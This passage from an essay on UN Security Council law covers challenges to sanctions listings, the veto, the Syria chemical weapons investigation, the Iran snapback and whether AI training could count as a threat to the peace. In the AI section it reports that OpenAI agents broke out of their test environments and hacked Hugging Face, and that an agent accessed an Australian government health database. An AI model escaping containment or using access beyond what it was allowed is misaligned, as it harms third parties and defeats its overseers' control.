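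On 3 September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice disagreed. It held that the regulation had to respect the fundamental rights protected by EU law, even though it carried out a UN decision exactly as written. The judges accepted that the EU could freeze assets without warning, because a suspect who had been warned would move the money. But afterwards the EU had to tell Kadi the grounds and let him answer them. The EU had done neither, so the judges annulled the freeze as it applied to him and to Al Barakaat, a foundation in Sweden. They left the freeze in force for up to three months to let the EU correct the procedure.

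The EU obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, received his reply and kept him on its list. He sued again. In its second judgment, on 18 July 2013, the Court of Justice held that a listing needs a solid factual basis. EU judges must check that at least one of the stated reasons is supported by evidence and is enough on its own to justify the measure. The EU authorities carry the burden of proof, so the listed person does not have to prove a negative. Judges may look at secret material and decide how much of it the person can see. If the authorities will not or cannot produce it, the judges must decide without it.

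Kadi won on that test. Most of the allegations were specific enough for him to answer, and he had answered them in detail, but the EU had no evidence to rebut his denials. The governments that had accused him might have had some, but the EU was relying on a summary of a file it had not seen, much as Council members had relied on the prosecutors' account in 1992.

Critics of these judgments, including the British government in the second case, worried that EU members would have to choose between obeying their own courts and obeying the Charter. The difficulty is real, because Article 103 makes no exception for domestic courts. Kadi's case never forced that choice, because the UN committee had removed his name in October 2012, nine months before the final judgment.

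EU judges have applied similar tests to companies. In 2010 the EU went beyond the UN's sanctions on Iran and froze the assets of Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, for allegedly supporting the nuclear programme. The EU's General Court annulled the listing in January 2013 for lack of adequate reasons and evidence, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2016. Annulling the listing raised no conflict with the UN Charter because the listing was the EU's own. Iran itself never had a comparable chance to test the suspicions about its nuclear programme.

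### Nada and Al-Dulimi at Strasbourg

Switzerland is outside the EU, so challenges to UN listings there eventually reached the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman, lived in Campione, an Italian enclave of less than two square kilometres inside Switzerland. The UN listed him in November 2001, and the travel ban later confined him to the enclave for years. Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation of him in 2005 because they could not substantiate the accusations, but he stayed on the list until September 2009.

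In September 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated Youssef Nada's right to private and family life and his right to an effective remedy. The court did not say that a state may disobey the Security Council. It held that Switzerland had some freedom in how it applied the UN travel ban and had not used that freedom to soften the effects on him. Switzerland had also taken more than four years to tell the UN committee that its own investigation had found nothing against him.

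The Al-Dulimi case dealt more directly with the evidence. In April 2004 a Council committee listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi and Montana Management, a Panama-registered company he ran. The committee described him as a former head of finance for Iraq's intelligence services. Switzerland froze their assets and prepared to transfer them to a fund for Iraq's reconstruction. Swiss judges checked that the names were on the list but refused to examine whether they belonged there.

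The Strasbourg court ruled against Switzerland in June 2016, by fifteen votes to two. It presumed that the Council does not mean to make states violate human rights unless it says so clearly, and the resolution had not expressly excluded review by the courts. Swiss judges therefore had to ensure that the listing was not arbitrary and give the applicants a genuine chance to show that it was.

That test is easier for a government to pass than the one EU judges applied to Kadi, because a listing can be mistaken without being arbitrary, and here the applicants had to show that it was arbitrary. The reasoning also allows the Council to prevent review by stating in a future resolution that no court may examine a listing. The Council would have to defend such a clause in public, and that may be a better protection than the test.

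### The Ombudsperson

The Kadi litigation and similar cases put pressure on the Council to offer some review of its own. Resolution 1904 of December 2009 created the Office of the Ombudsperson for the al-Qaeda sanctions list, which now also covers the Islamic State group. A listed person or company can apply to the Ombudsperson for removal without the support of any government.

The Ombudsperson begins by gathering information, chiefly from the governments that proposed the listing or know about the applicant. This takes up to four months and can be extended by two. A two-month dialogue follows, which can also be extended by two months. During the dialogue, the Ombudsperson usually meets the applicant, puts the allegations to them and records the answers. Some governments have agreed to show the office confidential material, but the applicant does not see it.

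The Ombudsperson considers whether there is enough information to provide a "reasonable and credible" basis for the listing. A criminal court would require far more. The first Ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, defended the lower standard by arguing that sanctions are preventive and do not punish a crime. The test also applies to present circumstances, so someone who supported al-Qaeda in 2001 and has since broken with it can come off the list. Removal therefore does not mean that the original listing was wrong.

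The Ombudsperson's recommendation goes to the Council's sanctions committee, which has the same fifteen members as the Council. Since June 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all fifteen agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council, so one hostile government can no longer block removal within the committee. Neither the committee nor the Council overturned such a recommendation in the office's first ten years. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name, it stays on the list.

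Roughly three-quarters of the requests completed in that first decade ended in removal, which means that many listings failed even a modest test under independent review. That share is not an error rate for the whole list, because people with a strong case were more likely to apply and some succeeded because they had changed.

The office still falls short of a court. It cannot order a government to produce evidence, it can only make recommendations, and applicants do not receive its full reports. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice concluded that the UN's procedures, even as improved, did not guarantee effective judicial protection. The office also covers only one of the Council's lists. People and companies on the others, such as the one for North Korea, apply through a "focal point" in the UN Secretariat, which cannot recommend removal.

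### What each route can undo

| Route | What it tests | Time taken | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's case at the International Court of Justice (Lockerbie) | Rights under a treaty; perhaps the legal force of a resolution | 11 years, with no ruling | At most, duties between the two states in the case |
| Advisory opinion (Namibia) | Legal objections to a UN decision | 11 months | Nothing directly, since it is not binding |
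| EU courts (Kadi) | Whether evidence supports at least one sufficient reason | Nearly 7 years from listing to the first win | The freeze within the EU |
| European Court of Human Rights (Al-Dulimi) | Whether national judges could check that a listing was not arbitrary | 12 years from listing | Nothing directly; the state must put right its violation |
| Ombudsperson | Whether a reasonable and credible basis exists now | Usually about a year | The UN listing itself, in every country |

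Named people and companies can therefore get more review than states can, and only reviews of their listings have tested the evidence. Someone on the al-Qaeda list with assets in Europe has the most recourse, because they can use both the Ombudsperson and the courts. A company listed under the North Korea sanctions, with its money in a country whose judges will not question UN decisions, may have no more recourse than the state itself. None of the European courts was quick, and a seven-year asset freeze can ruin a business even if it wins its case.

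None of these routes allows review of the Council's original determination either. Kadi denied helping al-Qaeda, which is the kind of claim judges routinely hear, but he did not dispute that al-Qaeda threatened the peace. A state such as Libya usually disputes the accusation that led to the finding. If it succeeded, it would undermine measures that bind every UN member, so governments have more reason to resist its challenge than to resist one man's attempt to regain access to his bank account.

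A state can also ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the Court, which requires neither an opponent's consent nor the Council's approval. The Assembly can make the request by a majority vote, and no member has a veto. Schwebel himself accepted that the judges may examine the Council's resolutions in advisory proceedings. In 2004 the Court answered the Assembly's question about the wall Israel was building in the occupied West Bank, although the Council was also dealing with the conflict. An accused government would have to persuade much of the world to support its request, and the Council could leave the sanctions in place whatever the judges said.

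## The veto and the attempts to limit it

Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a finding of a threat to the peace, though no court can block one. In November 2017 Russia ended a UN investigation into chemical attacks in Syria by vetoing its renewal, three weeks after the investigators blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. Governments have been trying to limit the veto since 1946. Their most effective mechanism restored UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025 despite opposition from Russia and China. A year later, those two countries were still preventing the Council from monitoring the sanctions.

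### What Article 27 requires

Under Article 27, any nine members can carry a procedural decision. Every other decision needs nine votes that include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Any seven members can therefore block a decision by withholding their votes, and a permanent member can block a non-procedural decision alone.

The word "concurring" suggests that all five permanent members must vote in favour, but since 1946 the Council has not treated an abstention as a veto. South Africa challenged this practice in the Namibia case, because two permanent members had abstained when the Council asked for the Court's opinion. The judges replied that the Council had long read the article this way and that UN members generally accepted it. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a guide to the Council's working methods, gives the extreme example of resolution 2504, on aid to Syria,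 which the Council adopted in January 2020 with only one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining.

The rule Libya invoked against its accusers requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from decisions on peaceful settlement, under Chapter VI and Article 52(3). A permanent member may therefore veto Chapter VII sanctions against itself. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on this formula at Yalta in February 1945. They accepted that a great power should not judge its own case when the Council could only recommend a settlement, but they did not accept that other states could order enforcement against it. At San Francisco the sponsoring powers also defended the veto over investigations, arguing that an inquiry could start a chain of events that ended in enforcement.

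Even where the duty to abstain applies, members seldom insist on it. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the referendum it was backing in Crimea, and *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* notes that no Council member claimed Russia had to abstain. Australia and Ukraine raised the rule in October of that year, during a general debate on working methods.

The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so a permanent member cannot use it to prevent a discussion. When Russia and China objected to a meeting on Iran in March 2026, the Council overruled them by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

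### The investigation in Syria

In resolution 2118 of September 2013, the Council described chemical weapons in Syria as a threat to the peace and decided to impose measures under Chapter VII if anyone used them there again. In August 2015, with Russian and American support, it created a Joint Investigative Mechanism with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons. OPCW inspectors could establish that an attack had taken place, and the new body had to find out who was responsible. By late 2016 it had attributed three chlorine attacks to Syrian government forces and a mustard gas attack to the Islamic State group.

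On 28 February 2017 the Council voted on whether to impose the measures it had promised. The draft would have sanctioned Syrian officials and organisations linked to the attacks, restricted arms sales and set up a panel of experts, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *UN Security Council vetoes undermine accountability for chemical weapons use in Syria*. It received the nine votes it needed, but Russia and China vetoed it. China's ambassador said it was "too early to reach a final conclusion" while the investigation continued, as *Russia, China veto UN resolution on Syria sanctions* reports. Russia's deputy ambassador said the findings "lack convincing evidence", as quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *UNSC Draft Resolution on Syria Sanctions Based on Biased Data* (2017).

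Five weeks later, on 4 April, sarin killed about 100 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun and affected another 200. Edmond Mulet, who led the investigation, presented its findings to the Council on 7 November. His team had interviewed more than 30 witnesses and examined 2,247 photographs and 1,284 videos. It had considered eight explanations, including that someone had staged the attack to incriminate the government, and found no proof of staging. Experts thought a bomb dropped from an aircraft had most likely made the crater, and Syrian aircraft had been close to the town at the time. The most specific evidence was a laboratory match between markers in the sarin and an ingredient from Syria's stockpile. Mulet said these points together were "unmistakable evidence" of Syria's responsibility.

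The investigation also had gaps, which Mulet acknowledged. His team could not identify the aircraft or establish that it had taken off from the Shayrat air base, and it considered Khan Shaykhun too dangerous to visit. It did visit the base but took no samples, because it did not know where to look on a site of about ten square kilometres.

The representative of Russia, Syria's ally, objected that the team had worked remotely and could not show who had handled the samples since the attack. He also rejected wording such as "most likely". Syria's ambassador said that the report used "likely" or "unlikely" 32 times. According to the United Nations' *Government, ‘Islamic State’ Known to Have Used Gas in Syria*, Kazakhstan also found the conclusion about the aircraft unconvincing, and Ethiopia did not see how the investigators could be so confident. Both countries still wanted the work to continue.

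| Date in 2017 | Draft | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Sanctions over the earlier attacks | 9–3–3 |
| 12 April | Condemnation of the Khan Shaykhun attack and a demand that Syria cooperate | 10–2–3 |
| 24 October | One-year renewal of the investigation | 11–2–2 |
| 16 November | American text for a one-year renewal | 11–2–2 |
| 16 November | Russian text for a renewal with changes to the investigation | 4–7–4 |
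| 17 November | Japanese text for a 30-day renewal | 12–2–1 |

Russia vetoed every draft in the table except its own, which failed for lack of votes. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said on 24 October, two days before the report was due, that the Council should read the findings before renewing the mandate. He also said that Russia would accept clear and incontrovertible evidence of guilt, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. After the report came out, he said that Russia would support a renewal only if the Council corrected the investigation's "fundamental flaws".

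Japan tried to meet that demand with its draft of 17 November. The draft would have kept the investigators at work for 30 days while the Secretary-General proposed changes to their structure and methods. Russia vetoed it a few hours before the mandate expired at midnight (United Nations, *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism*, 2017).

Doubts about the evidence do not easily explain that vote. The case against Syria had real weaknesses, but further investigation could have addressed them, and the veto ended the investigation. The Council had sanctioned Libya on much less evidence, yet it never imposed sanctions on Syria for using chemical weapons.

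Other states were able to replace the investigators. In June 2018 the members of the chemical weapons treaty voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify attackers. Its new team later held the Syrian air force responsible for several attacks, including a chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. No state can veto a decision of the treaty's members, but the members cannot require all UN states to impose sanctions.

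### The Baruch Plan

The United States was the first government to propose an exception to the veto. On 14 June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all atomic work that could lead to a weapon, and inspect and license the rest. States that broke the rules would face immediate and certain punishment. Baruch wanted the permanent members to give up the veto on this subject alone, saying "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

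Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would first ban atomic bombs and require states to destroy them. He insisted on keeping the veto. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories to outsiders while the United States kept its bombs until the authority was working. In 1946 the United States could count on most of the votes in the UN. If the Soviet Union had given up the veto, states friendly to the United States would have judged whether it had complied.

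Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in August 1949, so the plan might have failed even without the clause on the veto. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the American study on which Baruch built, thought the punishment provisions would destroy any chance of Soviet agreement. The provisions also could not have guaranteed punishment, since punishing a great power would have meant war under any voting rule.

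The commission approved the plan's main points in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect unless the Soviet Union joined the treaty, and in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution endorsing the commission's proposals. A permanent member can also block changes to the Charter, because Article 108 requires all five to ratify any amendment.

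### How snapback reversed the veto

In 2015 the permanent members accepted an exception to the usual effect of the veto. Iran wanted UN sanctions lifted under that year's nuclear agreement, but the United States and its European allies feared that Russia or China would veto reimposing them if Iran broke its promises. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously, lifted the sanctions but provided that they would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a single veto could restore the sanctions but not block them.

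Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes the procedure and how the three European parties to the agreement, Britain, France and Germany, used it.

| Step | Rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute procedure | A party may take its complaint to the agreement's Joint Commission, with up to 35 days to settle it | The Europeans began this in January 2020 and then suspended it |
| Notice | A party may notify the Council of "significant non-performance", which starts a 30-day period | The Europeans did so on 28 August 2025 |
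| Draft | If no member submits a draft to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president must | South Korea, the president that month, circulated one on 8 September |
| Vote | The draft needs nine votes and no veto | It failed on 19 September, 4–9–2 |
| Return | If no draft passes within the 30 days, the old sanctions return | They returned on 27 September |

The draft of 19 September stated that the sanctions resolutions "remain terminated", so members who wanted the sanctions back voted against it. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it. This left the draft five votes short, so Britain, France and the United States did not need their vetoes.

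The Europeans did not have to prove their complaint to the Council or a court. Under resolution 2231, a party could give notice if it believed there was significant non-performance. Their evidence was strong. The letter cited a uranium stockpile more than 40 times the agreed limit, and IAEA inspectors had measured most of it before they lost access. But the procedure would have worked the same way with a weaker complaint, as long as one permanent member was willing to veto the draft.

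Snapback was also fast. It took 30 days to restore sanctions on Iran, whereas the first sanctions had come almost eleven months after the IAEA's referral. The Europeans had reason to hurry, because their right to use the procedure would expire on 18 October and Russia would hold the Council's presidency that month.

During the 30 days, they offered to postpone the deadline if Iran restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an inspection agreement in Cairo, but it set no deadlines and did not satisfy the Europeans. On 26 September Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months. The Council rejected their draft by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions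 returned at 8 p.m. the next day.

Iran then announced that it would suspend its new agreement with the IAEA, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports. The sanctions did not bring the inspectors back. Iran's foreign minister had warned the Council that restoring the sanctions would lead to a dangerous escalation, and a wider war began five months later. Snapback may not have caused the war, since Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran in the June before the sanctions returned.

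### The Russian and Chinese objections

Russia and China maintain that the sanctions never returned. After the vote of 26 September, Russia's representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback."

One of their arguments is that states that break an agreement cannot use its penalties. The United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018, and Iran complained that the Europeans then failed to deliver the promised economic benefits and kept some of their own sanctions. The argument has some support in the Namibia opinion, where the International Court of Justice held that a party that does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the same relationship. The argument had already succeeded politically against the United States in August 2020, when the first Trump administration tried to use snapback and most Council members replied that the country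 was no longer a party to the agreement.

The Europeans, however, had never left the agreement. Resolution 2231 gave the right to every remaining party, whether or not it had met its own commitments. The Europeans also argued that they had kept their own sanctions in place because Iran was already in breach.

Russia also said that the Europeans had not completed the dispute procedure. They had started it in 2020, but five years had passed since they suspended it. How much this matters depends on whether the procedure was legally required before giving notice or was only the usual practice. Under the resolution itself, the 30 days start when the Council is notified.

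The remaining argument is that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, which removed the Iranian question from the Council's agenda. This helps Russia and China only if they are also right that the snapback was invalid. Under the resolution, if the sanctions validly returned on 27 September, the snapback also cancelled the clause that would have ended them permanently in October.

The Europeans have the better reading of the text, but no court has ruled on it.

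### Whether states are applying the sanctions

The UN Secretariat and many governments treat the sanctions as binding. On the first anniversary of their return, the United States and at least 37 other governments promised to keep enforcing the restored resolutions, according to an Urdu-language report by Iran's Mehr News (2026). That September, Britain's ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, called them "binding on each and every UN member state".

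Russia and China do not apply the restored sanctions on Iran. On 1 October 2026 the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said his government had information that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025 (The National, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). If so, the deliveries broke the restored arms embargo. He did not publish the information, and the UN has no independent experts who could check it.

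Snapback legally restored the monitoring bodies but did not staff them. The Council must agree by consensus on who chairs the sanctions committee and who sits on its panel of experts, so any member can hold up the appointments. In April 2026 Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel, according to diplomats cited in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (The National, 2026). By September the committee still had no chair and could not work.

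The panel's mandate also needed renewing each year, so a permanent member could end it with an ordinary veto. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a United States proposal to extend it. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Russia had ended the North Korea panel the same way in 2024. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) mentions that Western governments might set up a monitoring team outside the UN, as they did for North Korea. Waltz has since said that the United States will pursue one.

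About a week before those vetoes, the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years. The Council has a new referral, but either country could veto any additional measures.

Snapback has given governments a legal basis for enforcing the sanctions if they want to, and it has put pressure on states that are not close to Russia or China. It could not make those two permanent members carry out measures they reject. It also depended on all five permanent members having agreed to it in advance, and on the Council having already written the sanctions it restored. Negotiators could put a similar clause in another treaty, such as one on AI, but they would need the same conditions, which are hard to reproduce. They could at least avoid the weakness in snapback by writing terms that stop any single member from blocking the return of the committee and its experts.

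### What the General Assembly can do

The General Assembly has no veto, and since 1950 it has had a procedure for acting when the Council cannot. When North Korea invaded the South that June, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council, so the Council could recommend military help for South Korea. After the Soviet delegate returned in August and began to block further decisions, the United States took the matter to the Assembly, which adopted resolution 377, known as Uniting for Peace.

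If disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression, the Assembly may take up the matter at once. It can recommend collective measures, but it can recommend armed force only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, not in response to a threat alone. If the Assembly is not in session, nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency meeting within 24 hours. No permanent member can veto the Council's vote to call one, because the vote is procedural.

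The results have depended on which state was under pressure. Britain and France vetoed drafts on their attack on Egypt in 1956, and the Assembly then called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force. The two countries withdrew within weeks, but mainly because the United States was threatening their finances. The Assembly also demanded that Soviet troops leave Hungary that year, but they stayed. In March 2022, after Russia had vetoed a draft on its invasion of Ukraine, 141 states voted for an Assembly resolution demanding that it withdraw, but Russia ignored the demand.

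The Assembly has recommended economic measures too. In May 1951 it called on states to stop sending arms and strategic materials to China, whose troops were fighting in Korea, but states had no duty to comply. Article 103 does not cover such recommendations, so a government that cuts off trade at the Assembly's request may still be liable for breaching a trade agreement.

In April 2022 the Assembly adopted resolution 76/262 without a vote, on a proposal led by Liechtenstein. The Assembly's president must now call a debate within ten working days of every veto, except when an emergency session is already dealing with the same situation. The debate on the Iran panel took place on 1 October 2026, ten working days after the veto. Waltz accused Russia and China of choosing to "defang some of the only teeth this institution has" (JNS, *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions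 panel*). Nebenzia defended the veto and promised to continue opposing the sanctions, and the panel remained closed.

These debates make permanent members explain their vetoes to all 193 UN members, which a government that cares about its standing may want to avoid. Vetoes have still not become rare. The Assembly's power to collect evidence may be more useful. In December 2016, with the Council deadlocked over Syria, the Assembly created a body to gather and preserve evidence of serious crimes there for future trials.

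### Promises to hold back

In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the five permanent members agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. A separate code of conduct from the same year commits its signatories not to vote against credible draft resolutions meant to stop or prevent genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than 100 states have signed the code, including Britain and France. China, Russia and the United States, which have cast every veto since 1989, have not signed it. The pledges are not legally binding, and they cover only atrocities, so a suspected weapons programme would normally fall outside them.

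### The case for the veto

The great powers would not have accepted the Charter without the veto. At San Francisco, the American senator Tom Connally told delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. He ripped up a copy of the draft in front of them. The League of Nations had shown what could happen when a major power rejected its decisions. Japan left after the League condemned its seizure of Manchuria. The League had little influence over any great power by the time it expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland.

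Nuclear weapons have strengthened the argument for the veto, which keeps the Council from issuing orders that it could not enforce or that could start a nuclear war. On 25 February 2022 eleven Council members voted for a draft resolution deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Russia vetoed it. Without the veto, the same majority could have ordered every UN member to impose sanctions on Russia, or authorised force against a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. China and others would probably have refused to obey, and governments that did obey might have been drawn into a confrontation they had not chosen.

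The veto does not prevent all such confrontations, because states can act without the Council. In April 2017, three days after the sarin attack, the United States fired missiles at the Shayrat air base without a Council resolution. Russian troops were stationed at the base, and the United States had warned Russia beforehand.

The argument from nuclear war also applies to only some vetoes. It is strongest when the Council is considering action against a permanent member, and it still has some force if that member has troops in the accused state, as Russia did in Syria. It hardly applies to travel bans on Syrian officials, and not at all to an investigation or a panel that reads shipping records. The sponsoring powers' warning about a chain of events does little to justify vetoing an investigation or a panel, because the Council could not order sanctions without a separate decision, which could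 also be vetoed.

Another defence of the veto is that it may be the only way to stop the Council from acting on a false accusation, since no court can readily overturn a determination. France's announced veto helped to deny the United States and its allies a second resolution on Iraq in March 2003, when their main claim was wrong. But a permanent member can just as easily veto a resolution based on a true accusation, as Russia did over Khan Shaykhun. The veto also protects only governments that have a permanent member willing to use it for them, and Libya had none in 1992.

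## Whether suspected AI training could be found a threat to the peace

No treaty limits the size or capability of the AI models a country may train. The Council could probably still find that a particular training run threatened the peace, because Article 39 does not require a breach of law or actual harm. It would be much harder for Council members to show that the run existed and that the model would be dangerous.

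During a training run, thousands of specialised chips process large amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust an AI model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. The run produces a file of weights, which anyone who obtains it can copy. Larger runs generally produce more capable models. Governments worry that the most capable ones could help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks, or that developers could lose control of them.

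### The case from earlier findings

The Charter does not list the technologies that can endanger peace. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) describes the Charter as technology-neutral and notes that the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed". The Council therefore needs no new power to deal with AI.

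The Council's decisions on proliferation are the closest precedent for a training run. In resolution 1540 it called the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to the peace, whether or not anyone had used them. It also ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, although the NPT allowed enrichment. Enrichment and AI training can each serve civilian or military purposes with the same equipment. A government could argue that a model able to guide people through making a biological weapon would spread the weapons covered by resolution 1540. But Iran had hidden its work for years, the IAEA had found it in breach, and the destructive power of an atomic bomb was not in doubt.

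In its Ebola resolution, the Council found a threat that involved no weapon and no hostile government. That precedent could help justify a similar finding based on the risk that a developer might accidentally lose control of a model. However, Ebola had already killed more than 2,000 people when the Council acted. In resolution 2532 of 2020, the Council said only that the COVID-19 pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace and security, which is the Charter's wording for disputes that states should settle peacefully. If members would not call a worldwide pandemic an existing threat, many would hesitate to apply that label to a model that had not yet harmed anyone.

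Resolution 1373, on terrorism, is a useful precedent because it covers private groups and makes governments responsible for controlling them, and private companies train most of the largest AI models. But it is less directly applicable to suspected training because the Council adopted it after attacks that had killed nearly 3,000 people.

Lawyers have written more about cyber operations under Article 39 than about AI. Janos Ferencz, writing on the law blog Opinio Juris, concluded from the Council's past findings that a situation qualifies if it undermines regional or international stability by creating a risk of unrest or hostilities in the short or medium term. An attack on a country's critical infrastructure would probably meet that test, but a theft of data would not unless it might lead to fighting. He also argued that the operation need not break international law. The Tallinn Manual,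 a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records its experts' unanimous agreement that the Council may find that a cyber operation threatens the peace.

A training run could meet Ferencz's test if the finished model might cause a crisis, or if a rival government might bomb the data centre to stop the work. But a finding based on the risk of bombing would reward the rival, which could create a "threat to the peace" just by preparing to attack.

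*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes two incidents that made the danger from the models themselves less theoretical. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Neither incident brought any countries close to war, so neither would meet Ferencz's test on its own, but they support the claim that a more capable system could cause serious damage across borders without anyone intending it.

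The Council could ask a government to declare a suspected training run and admit inspectors, then treat a refusal as the threat, as it did with Libya. This would avoid much of the argument about whether the run itself is dangerous, but members would still need a reason to think the refusal mattered.

### Objections to a finding

There is no agreement on how much AI training is dangerous, whereas uranium's enrichment level separates reactor fuel from weapons material. Regulations have instead used the number of operations in a training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. An American executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report runs above 10²⁶. Neither measure banned training above its threshold.

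*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the size of a training run as only "sometimes" a proxy for risk. It also lists better algorithms among the main difficulties, because they let developers get the same capability from less computation. The Charter does not require the Council to set a threshold, but without one its members would struggle to explain why they had acted against one run and ignored a larger one elsewhere.

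Companies also train models for ordinary business, such as writing software, translating documents and searching for new drugs, and the leading developers are in the United States and China, two permanent members. A government under sanctions could complain of unequal treatment, as Iran did, and would have a stronger case than Iran if it had no record of concealment. Kelsen read Article 39 as allowing the Council to act against lawful conduct and to treat similar cases differently. That reading answers the legal complaint, but it would persuade few of the states that have to apply the sanctions. They would find evidence about the particular project more convincing, such as evidence that the developer had removed safeguards or was training the model to attack power grids.

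The third difficulty is that the harm may never happen. The Council would have to judge both whether the run exists and whether the model would do grave damage. Let e be the probability that the run exists and d the probability that its model would cause such damage if it does. The probability of a real threat is then

p = e × d.

Suppose e is 0.8 and d is 0.1, so p is 0.08. Under the earlier decision rule, p > W / (W + M), acting is better only if a missed threat (M) is more than 11.5 times as bad as a wrongful finding (W). If d is instead 0.001, M must be more than 1,249 times W. Better evidence about the data centre can raise e, but it does not settle d, on which experts disagree widely.

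Those who favour early action can answer that proof may come too late. Security Council Report notes that the dangers of a new technology may become clear only after it is in wide use, when they are harder to contain. This argument is much stronger for a short pause while inspectors visit than for a trade embargo.

These objections give members reasons to vote against a finding, and give other governments reason to suspect a pretext if the accusers compete with the accused for AI sales, but they would not make an honest finding unlawful. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) concludes that the implications of AI for determinations under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped".

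### How a treaty with a training limit would change the argument

Suppose states agreed by treaty not to train any model using more than a fixed number of FLOP without permission. Each government that joined would accept that larger runs were dangerous enough to restrict. The Council could then focus on whether a run had exceeded the limit, which is easier to test than a prediction about harm. A party to the treaty could no longer defend an unauthorised run as ordinary business.

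The treaty could also require states to declare their large data centres and open them to inspection. A refusal would then be a breach in its own right, as North Korea's was in 1993. If the treaty had its own inspectors, they could send the Council a technical record like the one it received on Iran.

The Council would still have to determine for itself that there was a threat to the peace, because breaking a treaty does not automatically create one. A company that exceeded the limit by 2% through an accounting error would hardly threaten the peace. The treaty would not bind a state outside it, but the Council could impose a similar limit on that state under Chapter VII, as it did when it made Iran's voluntary suspension compulsory. The permanent members would keep their vetoes in either case.

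### What the Council has done about AI

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024 (Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025)). At the first, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that both military and non-military uses of AI could have very serious consequences for peace (The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks*). The United States opposed the use of AI for censorship or repression, and China did not want it to turn into a "runaway horse" (The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*). The members took no concrete action, according to the trade publication Verdict. In 2024 Guterres urged the Council to set international guardrails and said delay would increase the risks (UN Geneva's *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms,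 UN chief tells Security Council* (2024)).

By the third meeting, on 24 September 2025, the American government and its position had changed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI globally (Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*). Russia questioned how AI as a general theme related to the Council's mandate. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, expected "super-powerful AI" to transform politics and daily life and called for resilience. France's delegate said that states must use AI for peace and the common good (United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*).

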